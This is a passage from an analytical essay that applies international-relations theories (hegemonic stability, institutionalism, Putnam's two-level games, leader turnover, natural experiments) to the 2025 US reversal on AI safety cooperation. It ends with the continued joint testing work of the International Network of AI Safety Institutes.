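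Twelve countries had signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, when Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017. The agreement could take effect only if ratified by states with 85 per cent of the signatories' combined output, which was impossible without the United States. Japan led the effort to rescue it, and the remaining eleven countries signed a new version in March 2018 that took effect that December. The new version suspended 22 provisions, many of which American negotiators had sought, including longer copyright terms and stronger protection for data on some medicines. The agreement survived with a new coordinator and shallower commitments, which is close to what one would expect from Snidal's argument.

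Trump also announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. The agreement's terms delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, and Biden brought the country back 107 days later. No other member left in the meantime, and according to Heinkelmann-Wild the members deepened the agreement's provisions. This was a mild test, however, because American negotiators kept their seats for most of the period. Staying in also committed the other members to little, since each country sets its own target.

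The wider record of Trump's first term is similar. Heinkelmann-Wild (2025), in *(De-)Coding "America First"*, counted 41 American challenges to 24 institutions and found the institutions largely resilient. His summary for the International Affairs blog, *Trump's defiance of international institutions* (2026), credits other Western powers, which sometimes accommodated American demands and sometimes filled the gap themselves.

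The evidence from other countries' exits is less certain. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, studied 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014 and found that, on average, a member's exit did not raise the risk of an organisation's death. A founding member's exit raised that risk about fivefold in the following year, while exits by economically powerful members were associated with survival. The last two findings conflict for the International Network, because the United States was both a founder and its most powerful member. Both are tentative, since only about 7 per cent of the 136 deaths in the data followed a withdrawal. The study also found that the departing state later rejoined in 40 per cent of cases, so some institutions may only have to survive until a government changes.

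### How AI differs from climate and trade

Heinkelmann-Wild estimated that an institution's chance of holding up was 29 percentage points lower when the United States was essential to its work. He judged how essential the United States was from press coverage, think-tank reports and academic studies. Some of the people who wrote these may already have known how the institution fared, so the estimate could overstate the difference. The finding is still worrying for AI. Japan could cut tariffs and Germany could cut emissions without American permission, but a foreign institute cannot test an unreleased American model unless the developer agrees. It can test models that are already public, including Chinese ones with open weights, which is roughly the reduced programme in the example.

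The International Network also had little of what helped other institutions survive. Institutional strength had the largest estimated effect on survival in Heinkelmann-Wild's analysis, and the measure included precise obligations, independent staff and powers to monitor members. The Network's founding members had made only qualified plans. Speed is also a problem. The eleven Pacific countries took more than a year to agree on a new text, and Kyoto's members waited four years for theirs to take effect. Trade rules can survive such delays, but a method for testing AI models may be out of date by then.

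Other differences favour survival. The United States did not announce an exit from the Network in any document between January and July 2025, and the other members did not have to rewrite a treaty or replace a large budget. But a member that stays can dilute a common project more easily than one that has left.

### Predictions for 2025

If Keohane and Snidal are right, the Network should have survived the reversal, with its other members still meeting and testing models together. One or more of them should have taken over the organising, as Britain later did, and found the money. The work should have become shallower, with fewer results from unreleased models and looser commitments. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, similarly predicts that universal bodies will weaken and regional arrangements will become more common, but that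 international institutions in general will probably not collapse outright.

Both this position and Kindleberger's predict shallower cooperation, but they differ over whether other states make up part of the loss. New exercises that other governments lead and pay for would support Keohane and Snidal. Evidence that the Network had kept its name and members but stopped producing joint tests would favour Kindleberger. Survival alone to late 2026 would be weak evidence for either side, since institutions can take years to decay and Heinkelmann-Wild allowed up to ten years before judging whether one had held up.

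## Two-level games: foreign agreements depend on politics at home

Keohane could not explain why American "nationalists" wanted fewer international agreements than "internationalists" did. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, treated such domestic disagreements as part of international bargaining. He pictured each national leader negotiating at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, officials, party figures and interest groups at home. He called the talks between governments Level I and the discussions within each country Level II. A move that makes sense at one table can be disastrous at the other, and a leader who neglects either may lose the agreement or office.

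Putnam thought it fruitless to debate whether domestic politics determines foreign policy or the reverse, since each sometimes determines the other. He wanted to know when and how this happens, and he began with a summit that neither explanation could account for alone.

### The Bonn summit of 1978

In the late 1970s Western governments agreed that the world economy was in trouble but blamed one another for it. The Americans wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to help the others grow. The Germans and Japanese thought they had managed their economies carefully and did not see why they should rescue countries that had overspent. The Germans also complained loudly about how much oil America imported.

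The leaders struck a bargain in Bonn. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a stimulus worth 1 per cent of West Germany's output, and Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda pledged new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth in Japan. President Jimmy Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. Their governments carried out almost the whole package, although Carter chose a gradual schedule that brought American oil prices to world levels only by October 1981.

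According to Putnam, the deal worked because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the foreigners were demanding. Schmidt's office, the economics ministry and the trade unions favoured a stimulus but could not overcome the finance ministry, the central bank and a coalition partner. Schmidt acted reluctant in public and "let himself be pushed". In Tokyo, the trade ministry and its business allies used American pressure as an argument against the finance ministry. American negotiators sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil. Putnam concluded that the foreign pressure would have failed without these minorities, who would probably have lost without it.

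The Bonn summit illustrates the theory but does not test it, because Putnam built his account around a summit that had succeeded. He also acknowledged that it is hard to establish what the three governments would have done without the summit.

### Ratification and win-sets

Putnam used "ratification" to mean any decision at home that an agreement needs, whether to approve it or to carry it out, and not only a formal vote such as the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs in the US Senate. If trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund, ratification has failed even though nobody voted. An agreement on testing AI models could fail in the same way if developers refused to give the testers access. Armies and government agencies can also withhold approval, so the theory covers dictatorships as well as democracies.

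The win-set is the set of international agreements that would gain the necessary approval at home. Constituents have to accept or reject the text as it stands, because any amendment reopens the talks with the other side. They therefore compare the agreement with having no agreement, and people who lose little when talks fail will support fewer deals. For this reason, Putnam expected self-sufficient countries like the United States to have smaller win-sets, make fewer agreements and bargain harder over them. The American win-set is smaller still because 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty.

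Governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so small win-sets make failure more likely. But a small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that a more generous offer would never pass at home. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that a new treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. The tactic backfires if the win-set is so small that it contains nothing the other side can accept.

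### Broken promises and foreign pressure

Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks an agreement it could keep, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot keep the agreement because it fails to win approval at home. In the trade talks of the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of calculating import duties, but Congress refused to approve the change.

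Voluntary and involuntary defection have different remedies. A government that expects to deal with the same partners again has a reason not to cheat them, but caring about its reputation will not give it the votes it lacks in the legislature. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, especially since a leader who has changed his mind can blame the legislature. The 2025 reversal was not strictly either kind of defection, because the United States had promised its partners so little.

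Foreign pressure can also change what people at home will accept, an effect that Putnam called reverberation. At Bonn it strengthened the minorities who wanted the deal. One German official who was late to support the stimulus explained that even the cautious Bank for International Settlements had eventually supported it. Pressure can also cause a backlash, which Putnam thought more likely if the public sees the country applying the pressure as an adversary. He believed that helpful reverberation was more common, mainly because governments tend to avoid public pressure when they expect it to backfire.

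Vance's speech in Paris was public pressure of this kind. European politicians who already wanted to loosen AI rules could quote it in support, while their opponents could present those rules as a defence against American bullying. The theory does not predict which effect would be larger.

### The leader's veto

For most of his article, Putnam treated the leader as a messenger with no opinions of his own, but he then dropped that assumption. Leaders negotiate to become more popular, to get policies they could not pass at home, or to serve their own idea of the national interest. Since an agreement normally needs the leader's consent before anyone can ratify it, a leader can block a deal that both countries would have approved.

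Putnam's main example is the Treaty of Versailles, which the US Senate never ratified. By his account, perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and of the Senate in 1919 would have supported the treaty with certain reservations, and Britain and France would have accepted those reservations. President Woodrow Wilson refused them, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing". On this reading, the president blocked ratification, though someone looking only at the Senate votes would blame domestic opposition. Wilson wanted a stronger commitment than the Senate did, so a leader who vetoes an agreement does not necessarily dislike international cooperation.

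Leaders are also reluctant to upset the groups that keep them in office. Putnam imagined a trade deal that would help Silicon Valley and hurt the steelworkers of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Ronald Reagan could have signed it easily, since he might win over Californian professionals and had no hope of the steelworkers' votes. The same deal would have been harder for Walter Mondale, his Democratic opponent in 1984, because he would have had to offend his own supporters.

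Putnam uses arithmetic to show that a divided country gives its leader more choice. Suppose 45 per cent of constituents want a pact on testing AI models but would rather have no agreement than a pact on export controls. Another 45 per cent have the opposite preferences. The last 10 per cent prefer export controls but would take either pact over nothing. Each pact then has 55 per cent support against no agreement, so the leader can get approval for whichever one he negotiates. If 90 per cent wanted the testing pact and rejected export controls, he could get approval only for the testing pact. Two presidents could therefore pursue very different kinds of AI cooperation without any change in public opinion between them.

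The leader's veto is weaker when refusing a popular agreement would endanger their hold on office. Foreign governments that know this can ask for more. Putnam thought American discontent over the Vietnam War had affected the Paris peace agreement in this way.

### A treaty on a scale from 0 to 100

An invented example illustrates the difference between a leader's veto and a domestic constraint. The strength of an AI treaty runs from 0, which requires nothing, to 100, which gives foreign inspectors access to every large training run. The foreign partner would accept anything from 30 to 80. American ratifiers, meaning everyone at home whose approval the treaty needs, would accept 0 to 40. A president who wants a treaty can therefore get one between 30 and 40.

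The same example shows why a small win-set helps in bargaining. If the ratifiers would accept up to 70, a partner that preferred a strong treaty could hold out for 70. Because their actual limit is 40, the partner cannot push an American negotiator who wants a weaker treaty above that level. If the limit were 30, the only possible treaty would be the weakest one the partner accepts, and if it were 29, no treaty would be possible.

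Now suppose that a president takes office who will accept at most 20.

| Situation | Partner accepts | President accepts | Ratifiers accept | Possible treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30–80 | 0–60 | 0–40 | 30–40 |
| President blocks | 30–80 | 0–20 | 0–40 | None |
| Ratifiers block | 30–80 | 0–60 | 0–20 | None |
| Both block | 30–80 | 0–20 | 0–20 | None |

Foreign governments see the same result in the last three rows, but the prospects for a treaty differ. If only the president is blocking it, he could change his mind or his successor could sign it. If only the ratifiers are blocking it, a new president would make no difference unless their views changed. If both are blocking it, persuading only one would not be enough.

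Evidence of what the ratifiers wanted would help to separate these cases, provided it comes from outside the failed negotiation. Useful sources include earlier votes in Congress, bipartisan bills, budgets, lobbying by companies, and polls from before the new president took office. If this evidence shows steady support for a treaty of 30 to 40 while the president refuses to negotiate one, he is probably the obstacle.

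The president's behaviour can also help show whether the president or the Senate is the obstacle to a treaty. A president who wants a treaty but lacks the votes will usually lobby for it, offer concessions to doubtful senators or look for a way round them. In *The Six-Party Talks*, Roesch refined Putnam's theory by separating the government's win-set from that of its "domestic principal", whoever it answers to at home. He expected a government to try to circumvent a principal that rejected a deal the government wanted. In American and North Korean policy on the North's nuclear weapons from 1994 to 2008, he found that shifts in the principals' win-sets, and changes in who the principals were, had been crucial to the fate of several agreements. In the AI example, a president signing informal arrangements to avoid a hostile Senate would suggest that the Senate was the obstacle, because a president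 who didn't want an agreement would have no reason to sign them.

The absence of a vote is weak evidence against a domestic constraint, because governments often abandon talks when they expect to lose at home. The ratifiers' views also aren't fully independent of the president's. Legislators from the president's party may support a treaty under one president and oppose it under the next, so the president's own veto can come to look like a domestic constraint. The best evidence would come from a case where only the president or only the ratifiers changed, such as an election that replaced many senators but left the president in office.

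### What happens when leaders change

McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, used data on trade between pairs of states to study how a new leader in one state affects trade. They expected the effect to depend on how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power. A change of leader caused trade to fall in autocracies, where a leader may depend on a small group. In democracies, where leaders need many supporters, trade stayed relatively constant whether or not the leader changed.

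Foreign governments may punish leaders rather than countries. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models states that refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated them until someone else takes over. Citizens then have a reason to remove that leader, provided they can do so without too much difficulty. A leader whom voters can easily remove should therefore be more careful to keep agreements. If America's partners reasoned this way about AI, they would blame the president for the reversal and be ready to work with his successor.

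Some new leaders inherit their predecessor's supporters, so a change of leader is not always a political change. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015) studied leaders' supporting groups alongside voting in the United Nations in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*. Leeds and Mattes (2022) extended this work to alliances, sanctions and trade in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, using data from 1919 to 2018 on countries with more than half a million people. They found more foreign policy change when a new leader relied on different groups from the old one. Democracies were at least as consistent as other countries, and often more so, except on trade, where a change of supporters made policy shifts more likely in democracies and other countries alike.

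This exception may still be consistent with McGillivray and Smith's finding that trade is stable in democracies, because the two studies measured different things. An average over all new leaders includes many who kept their predecessor's supporters, so it could hide larger shifts under leaders who did not.

In the interview *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Mattes (2023) gave two reasons why democracies have stable foreign policies. Leaders who need about half the vote tend to share many supporters with their predecessors, and legislatures, courts and officials can obstruct those who still want a sharp change. The United States was so consistent on sanctions that the researchers found an effect of new supporting groups on sanctions only when they left the country out of the data. Mattes also thought that Trump's first term broadly fitted the pattern.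 Trump criticised NATO but stayed in it, Congress stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia, and he made his biggest changes in trade policy.

These findings make the speed of the 2025 reversal somewhat surprising. Biden's AI programme had little formal protection, since a president could end most of it alone and no treaty prevented this. But leaders also control how their countries vote at the United Nations, and democracies were relatively consistent there too. A possible explanation comes from the same interview, in which Mattes warned, more than a year before the reversal, that a new government in a polarised country may undo its predecessor's policies for the sake of undoing them, whatever its own supporters need. Trump's first-day list of cancellations, which included the AI order among dozens of items, looks much like what she described.

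Other scholars have argued that international pressures should outweigh such domestic changes. *International Constraints, Political Turnover, and Voting Consistency in the United Nations* examined three such pressures: a state's security environment, its socialisation by other states, and its economic dependence. According to Old Dominion University, the researchers found that new leaders had consistent effects on UN voting across a wide range of international conditions. This counts against theories that predict foreign policy only from a country's external circumstances, including the version of hegemonic stability theory based only on power. However, UN votes are easy to change, and a government might be slower to give up an alliance or its supply of chips.

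### The price of approval for hawks and doves

One president may find it easier than another to get the same treaty approved. People often say that only Richard Nixon, an anti-communist, could have opened relations with China. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue that a more dovish president could have done it too, but would have had to give up more.

In one model, an arms treaty is safe only if the adversary honours it. The president and a few defence specialists in the Senate know whether it will, but the senator with the deciding vote does not. A very dovish president would like to cut weapons even if the adversary cheats, so his signature does little to reassure that senator. A hawk's signature is more reassuring, because a hawk would sign only if the cuts were safe.

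A dovish president therefore needs an endorsement from a specialist, who is often more hawkish than other senators and can demand something in return. This concession, usually extra military spending in areas outside the treaty, is called the ratification premium. The endorsement is still informative when everyone knows the president made a concession to get it, because the specialist would have demanded more to endorse a treaty he knew to be unsafe.

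Kreps and her colleagues compared two pairs of nuclear agreements, each pair with one agreement under a Republican president and one under a Democrat. The Senate approved Nixon's Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972. Nixon agreed to fund new submarines and bombers to satisfy the military, but he already wanted them. Carter needed Senator Sam Nunn's support for another treaty in 1979, and Nunn wanted military spending to rise by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year in real terms. Carter had asked for 3 per cent and eventually offered about 4. He came close to winning approval, but withdrew the treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

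The Senate approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia with no votes against. In 2010 it approved Barack Obama's broadly similar treaty by 71 votes to 26, after he promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal. Relations with Moscow had worsened between each pair of treaties, which could explain some of the extra difficulty. The negotiations with individual senators are better evidence because they show what the Democratic presidents had to offer and that they would have preferred to spend less.

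A president known for opposing AI regulation might likewise win approval for a safety agreement with China more easily than one known for worrying about AI risk, but he would first have to want the agreement. In the model, the most hawkish presidents sign nothing because the smallest cut the adversary demands is larger than they will accept, as with the president who will not go beyond 20 when the partner needs 30.

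The comparison with nuclear weapons also has limits. Kreps and colleagues noted that few interest groups lobby on arms control. Many lobby on trade, so a president has more groups to satisfy there and a smaller information advantage. AI is probably closer to trade, since developers have money at stake and often know more about their models than the government does.

### Predictions that could fail

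Critics can object that two-level theory explains any outcome after the fact. If talks fail, the win-sets must have been too small, and if a willing Senate never receives a treaty, the leader must have vetoed it. Putnam partly recognized the problem, writing that "metaphors are not theories" and that a testable version would need an account of who has power at home and what they want. An analyst has to establish those facts from evidence independent of the outcome. The theory then makes several predictions about the reversal that could turn out wrong.

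If the theory of two-level games is right, American policy should have changed fastest where the president could act alone, and more slowly where he needed Congress, the courts or the companies. If policy changed just as fast where legislation was required, that would count against the theory, unless votes and bills from before 2025 showed that Congress already wanted the change.

Putnam's theory predicts that other governments followed Washington mainly where strong groups at home already favoured lighter AI rules or tighter controls on China, as the German and Japanese minorities had favoured growth in 1978. The coercive strand of hegemonic theory predicts instead that the governments most dependent on American chips and protection moved furthest. If a dependent government gave way without domestic support, that would be evidence for coercion and against Putnam.

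As one test of his theory, Putnam predicted that governments that understand each other's politics would aim their offers and threats at undecided groups, because committed supporters and firm opponents are unlikely to change their positions. If he is right, foreign governments that wanted the United States back in joint AI testing should have courted wavering members of Congress and American developers. If they instead directed their efforts at the country as a whole, a simpler theory that treats each state as a single actor would explain their behavior equally well.

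The claim about the leader's veto is also falsifiable. If Trump's own preferences were the obstacle, a change in them should have been enough to reopen cooperation, even with no change in Congress or the public. His second policy shift, in 2026, is therefore an important case. If he had come to want an agreement and still could not get one approved, the obstacle would have been in domestic politics all along, or would have grown there since.

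## Whether the 2025 reversal can serve as a natural experiment

To test these predictions, analysts have to separate the effects of the reversal from those of everything else that happened in 2025. That would be easiest if the reversal were a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes one factor as if by chance. The political scientist Thad Dunning set the usual standard in 2008, asking for "a credible claim" that cases had fallen into the treated and untreated groups "as if" at random (quoted in Titiunik 2021, *Natural Experiments*). In *How plausible is as-if random?* (2012), he added that this question comes before any analysis of the data, because simple comparisons lose much of their credibility if the claim is unconvincing.

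### Leaders who died in office

Changes of leader seldom meet this standard, since voters are more likely to remove governments in bad times than in good ones. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. Of the 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000 in their data, 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, because a country's troubles may lead someone to kill its leader, and had enough data to study 57 of the remaining deaths.

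For each death, Jones and Olken compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after. If leaders made no difference, these changes in growth should have varied no more than changes at other times, but their variance was 31 per cent higher. Jones and Olken estimated that raising a leader's quality by one standard deviation adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The effect was larger in autocracies, at 2.1 points, and they could not detect one in democracies. As a check, they moved the dates of the deaths back by five or six years and found nothing unusual.

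With 57 deaths in the sample, a drought or war that happened to follow one of them would have had little influence on the overall result. But the method shows only that leaders matter. In China, growth rose from 1.7 per cent a year under Mao to 5.9 per cent after his death in 1976, but we cannot tell from the date of his death which of his successors' policies was responsible. The same problem makes it hard to separate the effects of a president's AI policy from those of his other actions.

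### The case for 2025

The 2024 election was close enough that chance could have decided it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2024 Election by the Numbers* (2024), Trump won the popular vote by 1.5 percentage points, the fifth-smallest margin in the 32 elections since 1900. Another 229,726 votes for Kamala Harris, divided as needed among Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, would have made her president. That is about one vote for every 680 cast nationally. Harris had helped shape Biden's position on AI risks, as ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco* noted, so she would probably have kept most of it.

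AI had little to do with the election result. PBS's *Economy ranked as a top issue* reports that about four in ten voters in an Associated Press survey thought the economy and jobs were the country's most important problem, and two in ten chose immigration. Fortune (2024) reported in July that AI had not become a top concern for voters.

American policy then changed on a known day, while the country's share of the world's AI computing power barely moved. On this reading, an event unrelated to AI changed what the American government wanted but not its power. That would make the reversal a nearly ideal test of Kindleberger against theorists who look only at power.

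The closeness of the 2024 election is open to dispute. PBS's *The size of Donald Trump's 2024 election victory, explained in 5 charts* (2024) reported that Trump's combined margin in the seven battleground states was about 760,000 votes, compared with about 46,000 in the seven closest states in 2000. But the reversal can serve as a natural experiment even if the election result was not close to random, as long as the causes of Trump's victory were separate from the causes of cooperation on AI, and they mostly were. The main exception is the technology industry. Fortune linked Vance's views on AI to his ties with Silicon Valley figures who wanted less regulation, and people with those interests could also lobby foreign governments, whoever was president.

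### Other causes at work in the same months

A close election still provides only one case. Every foreign government faced the same new administration on the same day, so there is no untreated group. Jones and Olken could average over the deaths of 57 leaders, but with a single case, any other event in early 2025 could explain the result.

Even a perfectly random election would not have isolated AI policy, because voters were choosing between presidents who each had a full set of policies. *When Natural Experiments Are Neither Natural nor Experiments* examines four published natural experiments and finds that random assignment alone did not give an unbiased estimate of the effect in any of them.

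The most serious obstacle to treating the reversal as a natural experiment is that Trump changed other policies at about the same time. On the day he revoked the AI order, he also ordered American withdrawal from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. Within months he had imposed tariffs on most of the country's trading partners, and European governments had begun to doubt that the United States would defend them. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) mentioned Vance's threats over American involvement in NATO if Europe did not respect "free speech", which tied the regulation of American technology companies to defence. A European government that softened its AI rules in 2025 may therefore have been worried about tariffs or its own security, and cared little about the American position on AI.

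Other governments also had time to prepare. Trump had promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order on "Day One" (The Washington Times, 2024), and the Republican platform repeated the pledge in July 2024. When officials met in San Francisco two weeks after his election to launch the International Network, they could expect him to keep his promise. They also knew that he had taken the United States out of international accords in his first term, as Government Technology pointed out.

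It was unclear in 2024 how much Trump would change AI policy. He had not said what he would do with the AI Safety Institute, and one expert quoted in *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024) saw no reason to expect a complete turnaround in its work.

Such expectations could bias a comparison of 2024 with 2025 in either direction. If the Network's members kept their commitments vague because they thought Washington would lose interest, part of the reversal's effect came before January, and the comparison will understate it. If they hurried to finish work before Biden left, late 2024 was unusually productive, and the comparison will overstate the effect. Officials had announced the San Francisco meeting by September, before anyone knew who would win the election, which is weak evidence against a last-minute rush.

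The claim that American power stayed constant is also open to doubt. On 20 January 2025, inauguration day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. DeepSeek (2025) described its performance as on par with that of o1, a leading model from the American company OpenAI. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value, and Chatham House thought that R1 had upset assumptions about who could develop powerful AI.

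The United States still had far more computing power, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* later estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. But governments respond to the lead they think a country has. If foreign ministers decided in February 2025 that the American lead was shrinking, a theorist who looks only at power could attribute any fall in cooperation to that belief, without conceding that American willingness mattered. R1 also gave governments a reason to put growth ahead of safety, because it suggested that a latecomer with fewer chips could compete.

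France had changed direction even earlier. In July 2024, Pouget wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that the French government had already given the risks of frontier models a lower priority for the Paris summit. A government-appointed commission had largely dismissed these risks as hype and suggested that they served to justify rules that would protect the dominant, mostly American companies. Preparatory groups had been meeting since that summer, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*, and trust in AI was only one of the summit's five themes. The French envoy Anne Bouverot, quoted in Neuillé's *From Safety To Action* (2025), said the organisers wanted something other than "safety" in the title because the word tended to focus people on risks and hold them back.

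The Paris summit would therefore probably have put less emphasis on safety even if Harris had been president. The French case also fits hegemonic stability theory poorly, since France was resisting safety diplomacy while the United States still fully supported it. Pouget thought the French alternative was at least partly designed to oppose the American and British emphasis on security.

Other European governments had their own reasons to change course. Britain had elected a Labour government in July 2024. That year Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published what Chatham House called a damning report on the European Union's ability to attract investment. Fuelle and Lang also mention 44 European chief executives who called for a delay to the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology. These pressures would have existed without Trump, though his election may have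 strengthened them.

### Comparisons that still carry information

A case can fall short of a natural experiment and still be useful. Crasnow (2015) makes this point in *Natural Experiments and Pluralism in Political Science* about Dunning's work, which judges such studies by whether assignment was as good as random, whether the causal model is credible, and whether the event is relevant to the claim under test. The reversal does poorly on random assignment but reasonably well on relevance. Four comparisons can hold some of the rival causes constant.

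The summits are poorly suited to comparing the same forum before and after the reversal because a different host chose the agenda each time. The International Network is better suited because its technical purpose gives it more continuity. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, by its launch in November 2024 the network had results from a first joint testing exercise, a joint statement on risk assessment, and more than $11 million in funding for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images and sound made by AI.

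The Network's record of joint testing after January 2025 can help to decide between Kindleberger, Keohane and the theorists who look only at power, but it cannot separate the effect of the reversal from the effects of tariffs, R1 or any other change that came at the same time. A new organisation also tends to do more as it settles in, so even if joint testing held steady, there could still be less of it than there would have been without the reversal.

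Comparing forums that need American consent with forums that do not removes some of the influence of tariffs and R1, which affected both. The G7 needs every leader's agreement to issue a joint statement, but France could publish the Paris text without the United States. That text, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) also posted, still listed "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI among its priorities and called for more international coordination.

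If cooperation weakened only where Washington could block it, the obstacle was the lack of American consent, as Putnam's idea of a leader's veto would suggest. If it weakened just as much elsewhere, Kindleberger may be right that other states do not fill the gap, or the coercive strand may be right that they adopt the leader's new preferences. The content of agreements matters as well as their number. The G7 agreed on an AI statement in June 2025, but it was about prosperity and adoption.

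Governments can also move their work from one forum to another, which makes the reversal's effect look larger than it is. Suppose two forums each agree on ten joint projects a year, and only one needs American consent. If members move four projects out of that forum after the reversal, it has six and the other has fourteen, a gap of eight, although the total is still twenty. The two kinds of forum also deal with different subjects, and it is easier to agree on a general statement than on a testing method.

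Comparing partners by how much they depend on Washington separates the coercive strand of hegemonic theory, which stresses dependence, from Putnam's theory, which stresses domestic support. Dependence on American computing does not vary much among the allies. Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France all played marginal roles in AI computing clusters in May 2025. Military dependence varies more, since Japan and South Korea host American bases and India does not.

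France is a poor test because both theories predict the same thing. Neuillé described a country that needed American chips and investors, which would give it reason to follow Washington. But France also had Mistral AI, a developer valued at more than $6 billion, and French negotiators had tried to weaken the AI Act before 2025 partly to protect such companies. A better test would be a government that relies heavily on American protection but has few domestic supporters of lighter rules, or one with the opposite combination. Even then, the effect of dependence would be hard to isolate, because the most dependent governments are often old allies that trade heavily with the United States, so they had more to fear from tariffs and may already have shared American views.

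Trump's policy shifted again in 2026, which allows a comparison of two policies under the same president. The membership of Congress is also nearly the same in both years, because the members elected in November 2026 do not take their seats until January 2027. Neither Trump's election nor a change of party control can therefore explain a difference between the two years.

This comparison tests the leader's veto. It is also relevant to Kindleberger's emphasis on willingness, provided American power stayed about the same. The remaining confounder is AI, which advanced quickly between the two years. New capabilities or dangers could have changed the minds of the president, Congress and foreign governments at the same time. Officials had also seen the results of the 2025 policy, so the second change was partly a response to the first.

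### A crucial case with limited evidential weight

The reversal was not a natural experiment in Dunning's sense. It also makes a poor interrupted time series, a design in which researchers compare measurements over long periods before and after a known date. Jones and Olken used five years on each side of a national leader's death. Governments had been holding summits on advanced AI for less than fifteen months when Trump took office, which is too short a period to establish a trend. The summits' direction was also changing before then. Pouget notes that South Korea had dropped "safety" from the name of its summit in May 2024.

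The reversal is better described as a "crucial case", meaning a single case in which a theory should succeed if it is right at all, or in which its success would be impressive. Kindleberger's theory should do well here, because a dominant state lost interest within months and the main institution was new and had few rules. If other governments nevertheless led and paid for joint testing, his theory would have failed under favourable conditions. A collapse would be less informative, since such a weak institution might have failed anyway. The same conditions are unfavourable to Keohane's theory, so continued work would strongly support it and a collapse would count only slightly against it.

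The case is an imperfect natural experiment because another state had the resources to take over the testing, and because CAISI still had a mandate to do some of it. If its staff kept working with foreign colleagues, continued cooperation would show little about how well other countries could cooperate without the United States.

This episode can therefore disprove strong claims more easily than it can measure effects. Joint tests that other governments ran without American help would disprove the claim that joint testing needs a willing American leader, but would not show how many more tests there would have been under Harris. A fall in cooperation after January 2025 would alone be only weak evidence that the reversal caused it.

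Evidence of why governments acted can add to that weight. A record of ministers weakening an AI law in return for lower tariffs would be stronger evidence than the fact that they weakened it after Vance's speech. Each rival cause should also have had other effects. If tariffs were the reason, governments should have made concessions on other rules that American companies disliked, such as those on digital services. If R1 was the reason, governments, including those with no trade dispute with Washington, should have put more money into their own models.

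## Whether joint work on AI continued without American leadership

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes kept working after the reversal. In July 2025 it published its largest joint test of AI models so far, and every founding member except the United States is listed as a participant. In December American officials hosted the Network's meeting, where it adopted a new name and a narrower programme.

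### What Washington contributed in 2024

At the launch in San Francisco, the American institute became the Network's first chair. It also led the first joint testing exercise with its British and Singaporean counterparts, according to NIST's *FACT SHEET*. This pilot tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, command of several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it was given. It did not test for dangerous capabilities, and Meta had already released the model for anyone to download.

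The United States also promised money through its foreign aid agency, USAID, which set aside $3.8 million for work on safe AI in poorer countries, including research on AI-generated content. Australia pledged about $1.4 million a year, South Korea $1.8 million a year, and three private funders $4.25 million between them. The American share was a third of the roughly $11.3 million pledged for the first year. This money was the part of the American contribution most exposed to the change of government, because the Trump administration closed USAID in 2025.

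### Testing without the Americans

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, in February 2025, which examined whether models that follow safety rules in English also follow them in other languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names six other participants, none of them the United States. Reuters reported, citing people close to the planning, that the new administration had also cancelled plans for AI Safety Institute staff to attend the Paris summit that month (*Trump's Paris AI summit delegation won't include AI Safety Institute staff*, BusinessWorld).

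American specialists therefore seem to have dropped out of the joint work within three weeks of the inauguration. But the members had announced in November that a broader exercise would follow the pilot, and they probably did much of the preparation while Biden was still president, so the February exercise is weak evidence of what they could organise after the reversal.

The third exercise is better evidence, because the members finished it almost six months into Trump's term. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists about 70 contributors and names the same nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten countries, which would include the United States, but the institute was probably counting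 the Network's whole membership, since the more detailed accounts all name nine.

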